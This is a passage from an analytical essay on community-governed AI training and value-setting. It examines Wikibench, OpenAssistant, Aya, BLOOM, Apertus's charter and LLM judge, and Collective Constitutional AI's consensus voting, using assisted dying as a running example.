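Who takes part would also matter more. The trial's participants were mostly regular patrollers, and the people whose edits they judged had no part in defining damage. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research in which anti-vandalism bots built by technically skilled patrollers had discouraged newcomers. Newcomers might well have wanted a more forgiving definition. With assisted dying, the people left out would include patients and their families.

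Some apparent moral disagreements, though, are about what a word means. Two people might label the same answer differently because one takes "acceptable" to mean lawful and the other takes it to mean something they would do themselves. A better definition could resolve that dispute, as one narrowed the dispute about links.

### From labelling cases to writing policies

Much of the group's later work aims to separate disagreements about wording from disagreements about substance. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 68 students in two university courses wrote rules on using generative AI for coursework. Some used the PolicyCraft system, where they posted concrete cases and voted on whether to allow them, regardless of the current rules. If most people would allow a case that a rule forbids, the rule needs rewording, but rewording won't help if they are split on the case itself.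 One draft rule let students brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas were ultimately their own. Someone posted a case that the rule seemed to forbid, others voted to allow it, and a participant revised the rule.

In the first course, 14 of the 19 rules written with PolicyCraft won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 in a group whose system didn't organise discussion around cases. In the second course, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. The second result is weaker than it looks, because both groups wrote about the same number of popular rules and the PolicyCraft group wrote fewer unpopular ones. Students from outside the courses didn't rate either set significantly higher, but the instructors condensed the rules and adopted them as course policy.

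Botender applies a similar method to an AI system's behaviour. Members of six communities on Discord, a chat platform, spent five days adjusting the instructions for a bot based on a language model. When someone proposed a change, Botender generated situations where the bot might misbehave or members might disagree about what it should do. Members discussed and voted on these cases, revised the instructions and started using them once enough members agreed. Kuo and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *PolicyPad* (2025), which Kuo co-wrote, describes a similar tool. A group drafts a policy, such as one that makes a model refer a user to a licensed financial adviser, and regenerates the model's replies to see what changes.

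Unlike Wikibench's participants, these groups could change what a bot did almost at once, but they did it through instructions and left the underlying model as it was. Language models may also struggle to apply rules as community members do, even when the rules are easy to state, according to The Signpost's review of an experiment in which models tried to fix biased edits under Wikipedia's norms. A community could use labelled cases like Wikibench's to check for this problem before relying on a written policy.

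Wikibench seems to have had no second trial, and none appears in Kuo's publication list. The closest successor on Wikipedia is a case study by Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025), *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*. It examines how a community can work out a shared concept, such as article quality, while developing an AI model of it. A newer project, *WikiAnnotate* (Ross, 2026), went back to using a separate website, where it invited editors with at least 1,000 edits to rate articles for pay, to help build automated assessment tools. The pay may attract people who would never have used Wikilabels, but the edit threshold would have excluded one of Wikibench's 12 participants.

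## OpenAssistant, an assistant trained on volunteers' conversations

Nobody trained a model on Wikibench's labels, but the organisers of OpenAssistant trained several on the work of over 13,500 volunteers. The project began in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to The Decoder, and ended in October 2023. LAION, a German association for open-source AI, ran it with Andreas Köpf and Yannic Kilcher, as Hahn reports in *OpenAssistant*. The volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an imaginary assistant, then rated one another's messages. The first dataset contained 461,292 ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. OpenAssistant is still the closest test of peer production of demonstrations and preference data for fine-tuning.

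### Small tasks, points and moderators

The project split each conversation into small tasks so that nobody had to write a whole one (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). If a volunteer submitted an opening question, or prompt, such as "Is assisted dying wrong?", three others reviewed it. If it passed, other people wrote competing replies as the assistant, and others wrote what the user might say next. The conversation branched like a tree and was complete at about nine messages.

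Volunteers scored messages on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity, and labelled any they considered spam, hate speech or otherwise unsuitable. At least three people then ranked the competing replies from best to worst. Volunteers who disliked a reply could rank it last or write a rival one, but they couldn't edit it as a Wikipedia editor could.

Small tasks attracted many people, but so many wanted to write prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the first release, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. Replying as the assistant earned more points because it took more work and often some research.

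Volunteers earned points that counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A reply earned extra points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if others voted it down. This is a sensible way to reward accuracy on factual questions, but on a moral question such as assisted dying, it also gives people a reason to write what most raters already believe.

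Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had flagged, and could delete any message, or everything a person had written, at their discretion. A "Trollboard" showed them which users had attracted the most complaints. Kilcher and colleagues describe no elections for moderators and no way to appeal their decisions. They checked the results by running a toxicity detector on 74,781 messages. The 3,422 deleted messages scored higher than the others on all six measures, though their average scores were still low. The detector couldn't show whether moderators had deleted more messages from one side of a moral dispute. But the project published the messages it had filtered out as spam, so outsiders can inspect part of what it excluded.

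### Merging rankings that disagree

The volunteers often ranked the same replies differently. To get a single order for training, the organisers used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Ranked pairs compares every two replies by counting how many voters prefer each. It then accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

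Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies about assisted dying. Reply A sets out the main moral positions, B suggests talking to a doctor, and C declines to answer.

| Number of volunteers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a circle, so no order can satisfy all three. Tideman's method accepts B over C and then A over B. Together these put A above C, so the method skips the majority for C over A. The final order is A, B, C.

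The organisers used the merged orders to train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings by giving each reply a score r. For each pair of replies, the penalty in training is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 if the higher-ranked reply leads by two points. The formula doesn't include the size of the majority, so a 7–2 preference counts the same as a 6–3 one. The reward model is also trained to score A above C, although five of the nine volunteers preferred C.

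With so few voters, the choice of method rarely mattered. Three people's rankings can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only if every majority is 2 to 1. There is then no weakest majority to skip, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The settings varied during collection, but those published with the dataset allowed only two replies per message, which makes Tideman's method a simple majority vote.

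Merging is more troubling when raters disagree about morality. Suppose ten volunteers split like the country in the earlier example, and each of three replies endorses one position on assisted dying. The six who would allow it for terminally ill adults rank the most permissive view second and "always wrong" last. The three who think it is always wrong and the one who favours the most permissive view all rank the majority's position second. The majority's position wins, and the most permissive view beats "always wrong" by 7 to 3. A reward model trained on this order would learn to give its lowest score to a view that three volunteers hold, below a view that only one holds.

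### Who controlled the guidelines

The guidelines were meant to keep such contests out of the data. Under them, raters were not supposed to rank replies by personal belief. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the volunteer writing the reply had to present "at least 2 common viewpoints" without adopting any of them. This resembles Overton pluralism, but a reply on assisted dying could follow the rule and still leave out the view of the smallest of the three groups.

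Other guidelines made firmer moral choices. Volunteers could not write anything that broke the law of Germany, Britain, the United States or their own country. They had to warn users about the risks of relying on the assistant for medical or legal advice, and to withhold information that could be used for self-harm if they plausibly suspected the user intended it. Volunteers would have to judge whether this last rule applied to a terminally ill person asking about assisted dying.

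The organisers issued the guidelines, and LAION invited volunteers to rate each one in a survey, suggest improvements, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the project's files on the software site GitHub. But LAION's instructions for contributors required at least one "owning reviewer" to approve a pull request. Volunteers could therefore propose a rule but couldn't adopt it, whereas Wikibench's participants rewrote the definition of damage themselves. OpenAssistant met only part of the definition of community-governed training data, because its volunteers had much more say in judging messages than in setting the standards for judging them.

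### Who took part

Kilcher and colleagues announced a survey on the project's Discord channel and received 270 answers, about 2 percent of the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1 percent identified as male, a higher share than among Wikipedia's editors, and the median age was 26. Active volunteers were probably more likely to see the survey and answer it, so these figures may not describe people who contributed once and left. About 40 percent of respondents had never contributed to an open-source project before, and over 95 percent were glad they had taken part.

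English and Spanish dominated the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning. They thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the project widely. Anyone with a big audience could change the mix of contributors in the same way.

A small number of "power users" also supplied a significant proportion of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents their values. Some people pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that they couldn't find everything. An assistant trained on such answers would learn some of OpenAI's choices, even though the data is credited to volunteers.

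### What reweighting could fix

The organisers could in principle have given women's ratings more weight, as Hill and Shaw did with women's answers to the Wikipedia survey. If the survey describes all the volunteers, at most 10.9 percent were women, since the rest identified as male. Even at that share, giving each sex half of the total weight would require a weight of 0.5/0.891, or about 0.56, for each man and 0.5/0.109, or about 4.59, for each woman, so one woman would count as much as about eight men.

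The price is precision, because half of the result depends on a small group whose individual quirks get magnified. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. As a share of the actual sample, it is

1 / (0.5²/0.891 + 0.5²/0.109) = 4 × 0.891 × 0.109 ≈ 0.39.

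The 13,500 volunteers would have an effective sample size of about 5,200, and the 270 survey respondents about 105. A project of this size could tolerate that loss, though the power users would reduce the effective size further.

Reweighting can't supply the views of women who never joined. Women who found an AI project through Discord were probably younger and more interested in technology than most women. Suppose that half of all women want an assistant to mention palliative care when someone asks about assisted dying, but only a fifth of the women in the project do. Counting each woman in the project eight times would still produce an estimate of a fifth for all women. Hill and Shaw could compare their respondents with a representative survey of Wikipedia's readers, but nobody had a similar survey of OpenAssistant's potential volunteers. The organisers also asked about gender in a separate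 form and describe no way to link the answers to the ratings, so they apparently couldn't have applied these weights.

### What the trained models could do

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned language models that other organisations had built. The simplest test used Falcon 40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Training it only on the volunteers' top-ranked conversations raised its average score on a set of standard language tests from 72.29 to 74.04. Their Pythia 12B model's score fell from 60.33 to 60.28, although they say that models using the data consistently beat their base models.

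Other language models rated the same Falcon model's answers above those of the ChatGPT of the time, 1192 to 1110. On a programming test, however, it scored 0.09, while ChatGPT scored 0.72. The volunteers' conversations seem to have taught the model to chat well without giving it ChatGPT's other abilities.

Further training with the reward model raised a LLaMA model's chat rating from 979 to 1068 but lowered its programming score from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that these mixed results were partly due to who wrote the ranked answers. OpenAI's raters had compared answers written by the model being trained, while OpenAssistant's volunteers compared answers written by people. A community that wants its rankings to change a model should probably rank that model's own answers.

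The project's training report, *Report (draft)*, found that the choice of base model affected the reward model's accuracy more than settings such as the learning rate did. The volunteers did not help build any of the base models.

### Did the volunteers' values reach the models?

Kilcher and colleagues gave one OpenAssistant model some of the political tests that Rozado had used on ChatGPT. Its answers were more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but the researchers called the results very preliminary. They did not compare the model with its base model, which may have been just as balanced before any training on the volunteers' conversations.

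*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, including three from OpenAssistant. Elle gave them multiple-choice questions and turned their scores for the options into a distribution of opinion to compare with people's. On questions from PRISM, an international collection of people's feedback on chatbots, OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model came closest to the respondents overall, scoring 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. The lowest of the seven scored 0.732.

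This is weak evidence that the volunteers' values were widely shared. According to OpenAssistant's page for the model, it was trained on a mix of the volunteers' data and preference data from Anthropic and other sources. A reward model that gave every option nearly the same score could also look close to a divided public without having learned anyone's views. On American opinion surveys, the seven models were on average closest to Southerners with less formal education, an unexpected result for a project with so many young AI enthusiasts.

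A finding of left-wing bias in an OpenAssistant model is not evidence about the volunteers' politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used three reward models, one of them from OpenAssistant, to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. All three favoured the left-leaning statements on average. But the page for the OpenAssistant model, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists training data from OpenAI, Anthropic and a synthetic source, and its files date from February 2023, before the volunteers' dataset came out. None of these studies compared how the same model answers moral questions when trained with and without the volunteers' data.

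### How the project ended

On 24 October 2023 Kilcher announced in a video that OpenAssistant was finished. Willison (2023), in *4th November 2023*, reports that the organisers counted it a success because other teams had trained models with the dataset, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderation. A user on LAION's GitHub page gave another reason, that many contributors had done a lot of work, lost interest and left. The organisers had seen this risk, since LAION's principles included releasing a first version fast, "while we still have momentum". Even when volunteers do the rating, a project like this needs money for servers and someone to deal with spam every week.

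The final dataset, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, has 128,575 messages for training and 6,599 for validation. Other developers were already commonly training models on the earlier release, and Fulay and colleagues list it among the standard human preference datasets. Kilcher and colleagues recommended using the OpenAssistant models only for academic research, but released the data under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The volunteers' judgements can thus keep influencing new models, although no community remains to correct those judgements or object to how developers use them.

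### Aya and the search for more languages

Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made more effort to recruit across countries. For its Aya project, 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up to write prompts and answers in their own languages. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that the organisers accepted anyone fluent in a language, whether or not they knew anything about AI. At first people could sign in only through Discord, but the organisers added Google accounts when they found that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries. They also made the site work on phones, which 46 percent of users relied on, and gave each language its own leaderboard.

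Unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, Aya's could edit one another's work. Of the 204,114 examples in Aya's dataset, 43,641 are edited versions of examples that volunteers had written. Aya's organisers still shaped the results. Midway through the project, they introduced a quality score and urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and the answers became noticeably longer.

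Aya's volunteers were more varied than OpenAssistant's, but still skewed. About 68.1 percent were men and 28.5 percent women, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. Among the men and women, weighting the two groups equally would give an effective sample size of about 83 percent of the actual one, compared with 39 percent for OpenAssistant. Asia supplied 58.8 percent of the contributions and Africa 27.4 percent, so Aya reached many people whom English-language projects miss.

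The worst gaps were within languages. The median language had 15 contributors, and five or fewer people wrote all the examples in 12 of the 65 languages. One person wrote all the Zulu examples, and another wrote all the Sindhi ones. If either had strong views on assisted dying, reweighting could not balance them, because no one else had written examples in that language. Effort also varied for reasons unrelated to the number of speakers. Malagasy had 14,597 examples, the most of any language, and Kurdish had 79.

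Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, was not among the 101 languages Cohere had planned for, but volunteers wrote so many examples in it that the organisers added it to the dataset. However, *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the developers left the Wolof examples out of training because they used only the languages they had chosen for the model.

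## BLOOM and Apertus, two models built for the public

OpenAssistant's volunteers adjusted models that other organisations had built. Two research projects instead trained language models from scratch for public use. An international workshop called BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, and a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025. Speakers of each language had far more say in choosing BLOOM's training text than Apertus's. But BigScience largely left others to decide how a model should answer a question like the one about assisted dying, while the Apertus team wrote a charter of values and trained its model to follow it.

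### How speakers chose BLOOM's text

BigScience lasted a year and had over 1,000 participants from 60 countries (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022, *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*). Participants split into working groups on subjects such as model design, social bias, and the sourcing and governance of data. Most were researchers or practitioners, so the community was specialised. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the work, and France provided time on a public supercomputer.

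The workshop began with widely spoken languages for which it could recruit fluent participants. Any three people who knew another language could add it if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the engineers processed them. Participants proposed 252 sources, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Participants selected the sources for 62 percent of the final corpus. The other 38 percent came from a general collection of web pages, and fluent speakers helped set the filters that removed unusable text in their languages.

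The corpus, called ROOTS, contained about 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages:

| Language or group | Share of the corpus, in percent |
|---|---|
| English | 30 |
| Chinese | 16 |
| French | 13 |
| Spanish | 11 |
| Programming languages | 11 |
| Portuguese | 5 |
| Arabic | 5 |
| Languages of India and its neighbours | 4 |
| Vietnamese, Indonesian, Catalan and Basque | 5 |
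| Niger-Congo languages of Africa | 0.03 |

The last row covers about twenty languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Together they had roughly half a gigabyte of text, a thousandth of what English had. Their speakers could decide which sources to include, but couldn't include text that nobody had written or digitised.

### Custodians, rights holders and a central body

Jernite and colleagues proposed a permanent structure for governing data sources after they were chosen. Data custodians would hold the text, either as providers, such as newspapers or archives, or as hosts that made it available to researchers. Rights holders, the people who wrote the text or owned the rights to it, would keep some control over its use. A central body, the Data Stewardship Organization, would connect these groups with developers and coordinate their rules and tools. Local decisions would follow local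 values first, which resembles the nested layers in Ostrom's principles.

The proposal is based on eight values, which the data governance group drew partly from the workshop's working documents. The values include privacy, a fair share of the benefits, and communities' right to decide whether public resources include their language data. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that completely open data could be exploitative, because outsiders might take all the profit. Jernite and colleagues acknowledged that their participants represented only a small part of the world's cultures, and that people who write standards early tend to protect their own interests. They made participation one of the eight values so that later members could revise the list.

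BigScience acknowledges in its paper on BLOOM that it didn't manage to set up the full organisation before training began, but it did put some of the ideas into practice. The team asked certain providers, including the French newspaper Le Monde, for explicit permission. It kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could trace each one, and it released them separately on terms that suited each. The standing international body, in which custodians and rights holders would share decisions over the years, remained a plan.

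### BLOOM without a policy on answers

All eight values concern people's relationship to language data and technology. A developer could not use any of them to decide whether a model should take a side on assisted dying.

BLOOM was a pretrained model that continued whatever text it received. Given the question "Is assisted dying wrong?", it might have produced an essay, a list of similar questions or an internet forum argument. BigScience researchers then fine-tuned a version, BLOOMZ, to follow instructions using many language tasks, such as summarising a passage or answering questions about it. The researchers who assembled the tasks influenced how BLOOMZ replied, but such tasks don't amount to a policy on how to handle moral disagreement.

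Workshop participants wrote an ethical charter and a licence that prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice. These rules applied to the people who built or used BLOOM, and BigScience did not train the model to follow them. Whoever adapted the model or wrote its instructions therefore mostly decided how it would answer contested questions. This avoided imposing the workshop's views on everyone, but the groups who had chosen the text had no say in how a later developer made BLOOM handle assisted dying.

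### How the Apertus team chose its text

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger of its two original models has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) count 1,811 languages in this text and report that about 40 percent of it isn't English.

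The team started from existing collections of web pages and reduced them with automatic filters. The first filter concerned consent. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The team checked the January 2025 version of this file for the million largest English sites and the million largest non-English sites in its collections. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, the team removed all its pages, including copies collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text. If the team couldn't find a site's file, it treated the site's text as usable.

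This is more than most developers do, but it gives the decision to the website's owner. A woman who described her father's death on a forum can't withhold her post if the forum allows crawlers.

Other filters involved judgements about content. In the twenty largest languages after English, the team used classifiers to keep only the third of documents that looked most informative, and later only the top tenth. In nine languages, it also removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores for toxicity, which covered violence and hostility based on race, gender, religion or disability. Unlike in BigScience, no group of speakers chose the sources for each language. The languages kept roughly the proportions they had on the web, so the forty largest after English account for 97.6 percent of the documents in the main multilingual collection, and about 1,770 others share the rest.

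The team had also gathered Swiss court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and texts in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. It left this collection out of pretraining to keep the process "as neutral as possible". However, the nearly 4.2 million examples it used for fine-tuning included 46,170 in Romansh. Another 7,047, about one in 600, came from OpenAssistant's volunteers. Their conversations reached a public model two years after their project closed, but there were too few to influence it much.

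Some projects select texts by licence. Common Pile and Common Corpus are two large open collections of works that are in the public domain or under open licences, and Apertus used some computer code from Common Pile. A writer can decide whether to release an essay under an open licence, which then lets strangers train models on it, including models whose answers the writer would find offensive. The licence gives the writer no vote on which other essays the collection includes or on what a model trained on them should say.

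### What the charter says and who agreed with it

The Apertus team made the second choice in the Swiss AI Charter, a constitution of 11 articles that fills a little over two pages. Articles such as those on accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm would suit almost any assistant. Others come from Swiss political traditions. The model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones, and "steady, careful steps" to abrupt change. Many people would agree with these preferences, but a campaigner who thinks gradual reform has failed would not consider the last one neutral.

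On assisted dying, the charter mostly points towards Overton pluralism. Under it, the model should acknowledge several viewpoints, present information neutrally and avoid taking sides too soon. It should also distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking a contested partisan position. That distinction is hard to apply here because one side sees choosing when to die as a fundamental right and the other sees protecting life as one. When a user asks for advice, the charter's presumption against actions with irreversible consequences also conflicts with its warning against paternalism. Swiss law doesn't resolve this conflict, since it permits assisted suicide unless the helper has selfish motives but leaves open whether any particular person should choose it.

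After drafting the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Roughly 143 of them, or about 88 percent, passed an attention check. Participants read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers. The lowest figure was 92.6 percent, for the article that stops the model from giving licensed medical, legal or financial advice.

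The published figures contain two small inconsistencies. Several answers have a share of 0.5 percent, which is less than one person in 143 (0.7 percent), and the agreement rates for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent, not the published 97.3. Neither changes the main finding that very few respondents objected.

The finding is less informative than it looks. Each article contains three to nine clauses, and respondents had to give one answer for the whole article even if they disliked one clause. They had no other charter to compare this one with. Most importantly, they judged principles rather than an AI's replies. Two people can both want an AI to prevent harm and respect autonomy, yet disagree about what it should tell a terminally ill man who wants to die.

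In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance and put sound reasoning first by a wide margin. They ranked collective decision-making, which contains the most recognisably Swiss principles, among the lowest. They also gave a low rank to the article on resolving conflicts between values, although it matters more for contested questions than almost any other article.

### From the charter to the model's answers

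The team first used the charter in fine-tuning, where 226 of the examples were questions and answers based on it. They used it mainly in the next stage, when they trained Apertus on 453,235 prompts. Qwen3-32B, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first sorted most of these prompts into controversial and uncontroversial. The team then added prompts from two other collections to the controversial group, which brought it to 72,698, or 16 percent of the total.

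The sorting mattered because the team applied the charter only when scoring prompts classed as controversial. For the others, it used an existing reward model, trained on 26 million comparisons that people and AI systems had produced together. The sorting method matched labels from volunteers at the two universities 73 percent of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the prompts. A question about end-of-life care could therefore be scored by either the charter or the preferences used to train the reward model.

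For each controversial prompt, Apertus and several other models wrote competing answers. Qwen3-32B, acting as the judge, then received the full charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged all nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of using only the most likely one. For example, if the judge assigned 50 percent to 7, 30 percent to 8 and 20 percent to 6, the answer scored 7.1. The five best answers then went through a round of pairwise comparisons.

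Finally, the team turned these scores into rewards. An answer's reward R is the share of ten of Apertus's own earlier answers that scored no higher, so an answer that matches or beats eight of them gets 0.8. The penalty in training is smallest when

new probability = old probability × e^(R/β) / Z,

where Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. After an adjustment for length, β averaged about 0.03. Matching or beating one more of the ten earlier answers therefore multiplies an answer's target probability by e^(0.1/0.03), or about 28. Training need not reach this target, but it pushes hard towards the answers that the judge prefers, regardless of how many Swiss residents would have preferred another.

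The judge therefore had to settle the conflicts that the charter leaves open. Its instructions were to answer with only a number, and not to think or explain. A Wikipedia editor who closes a dispute must give reasons that others can challenge, but the judge gave none. The team tested the judge by having the same AI model make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge could recognise a bad answer, but not whether it read the charter as the people in the survey would have, or how much the charter changed what Apertus says.

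### Who made the second choice

Imanol Schlag, one of the three leaders of the Apertus project, criticises commercial AI in his May 2026 slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), because a few people decide a model's behaviour "behind closed doors". He also explains that Apertus learned its behaviour without direct human feedback, and that the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI models should behave. Anyone can read the charter and the judge's instructions, but a small group of researchers still wrote the charter, and the public's part was to approve the finished text. In other projects, members of the public have proposed principles and voted on them.

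Sanders and Schneier (2026) interviewed Schlag in *Rewiring Democracy Now* and found that the project was largely independent of Swiss political institutions by design. The scientists didn't want to give up authority over their work or deal with the complications of political input. Sanders and Schneier, who admire Apertus, object that citizens expect more control over public utilities such as electricity or water companies. Independence does protect the model from politicians, since a governing party has no direct way to change its answers before a referendum, but it doesn't make the researchers answerable to anyone else.

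The best defence of Apertus is that others can replace its charter. The team released its code and data, and published the pretrained models separately from those it had trained to follow the charter. A patients' organisation could write different principles, run the later stages of training again and publish its own version, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Users of ChatGPT have no comparable power. People have a similar freedom to copy Wikipedia and start a rival, but that freedom did little for readers of Croatian Wikipedia.

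### Apertus in 2026

Hernández-Cano and colleagues had promised to open the charter to "a democratized process" with other institutions and communities. In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also handle images and reason before answering. They trained the models on several trillion more tokens and gave extra weight to law, medicine and science, including Swiss case law. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Apertus 1.5 follows the charter more closely, and the document is now called the Apertus Charter. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a page for people who run models on their own computers, still includes instructions to respect Swiss constitutional values and emphasise consensus.

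The new name suits a model that people increasingly use outside Switzerland. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus has had more than four million downloads, despite weak results on some important tasks. Current AI, an organisation that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI, chose Apertus for its prototype chatbot (EPFL AI Center, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). As its use spreads, a survey of Swiss residents becomes a weaker justification for its values. Users in Senegal or Indonesia have had no more say in the charter than in OpenAI's rules, although they can at least read how the team applied it.

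Outsiders have begun to contribute in other ways. In *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers credits its translation system with helping Apertus improve in the language. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton, best known for encrypted email, added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) writes in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* that this gives the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) adds that giving feedback is voluntary and that the researchers will use it to improve the model. Proton's customers probably care more about privacy than most people, and only a small share of them will volunteer feedback. Their ratings could eventually correct a judge that misreads the charter, but don't give them a vote on what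 the charter should say.

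## Collective Constitutional AI and Community Models

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to give the public a say over AI, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, a kind of vote that users of Apertus lack. Anthropic then trained one model on the rules with the broadest support and an otherwise identical model on rules its own staff had chosen. CIP explained at the launch that written principles suited the purpose because they steer a model directly.

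### How a thousand people wrote a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 US adults chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match the sample on race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an open-source program for collecting the opinions of large groups. It showed them short statements, such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and they voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, they couldn't discuss or edit one another's contributions.

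The organisers wrote 21 seed statements as examples, because people in early trials without examples were often confused. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The published average of 34 per person seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they considered irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275 statements.

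Polis also placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and found two clusters, or opinion groups. Huang and colleagues report that the groups had 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the sample. Anthropic's earlier account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), explains that the group sizes come from the raw data, before the organisers removed invalid participants and comments. Huang and colleagues' later paper reprinted the sizes without this caveat.

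### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, the organisers used group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. For a statement s and a set of opinion groups G, it is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g in G,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree". With two groups, the score is one group's rate of agreement times the other's. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

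Suppose that 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one support a statement. If the groups make up about 65 and 35 percent of the participants, as in the raw data, about 72 percent of all participants support it (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 0.72). The statement would easily win a referendum, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 because the measure gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. Huang and colleagues chose it to guard against a tyranny of the majority.

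A statement can also fail when both groups support it equally. If 80 percent of each group supports it, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, below the effective cut-off of 0.723. With equal support, it needed about 85 percent in each group (0.85² ≈ 0.723). Passing on a statement lowered its score as much as voting against it. If Polis had found three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90 percent in each.

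Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution rather than on anything participants had asked for. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be about equally dense because they knew the training method worked with a document of that kind. They acknowledge there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 qualified.

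Many statements must have been close to the line, and the votes were too few to rank those reliably. Spread evenly, 38,252 votes come to at most 139 per statement, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 85 percent of each group really supports a statement, the standard error of its score is about

0.85 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 49) ≈ 0.05.

A statement that would score 0.75 if everyone had voted on it would therefore miss the cut-off by bad luck about three times in ten. This matters little for near-duplicates, since another version of the idea would probably get through, but an unusual idea had only one chance.

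### The values that dropped out

The organisers had labelled eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial. Only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The others included calls to support democracy, protect free speech even when content might be harmful, and prioritise marginalised communities. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were left out because the groups did not reach consensus on them, so the constitution does not rank either principle above the other.

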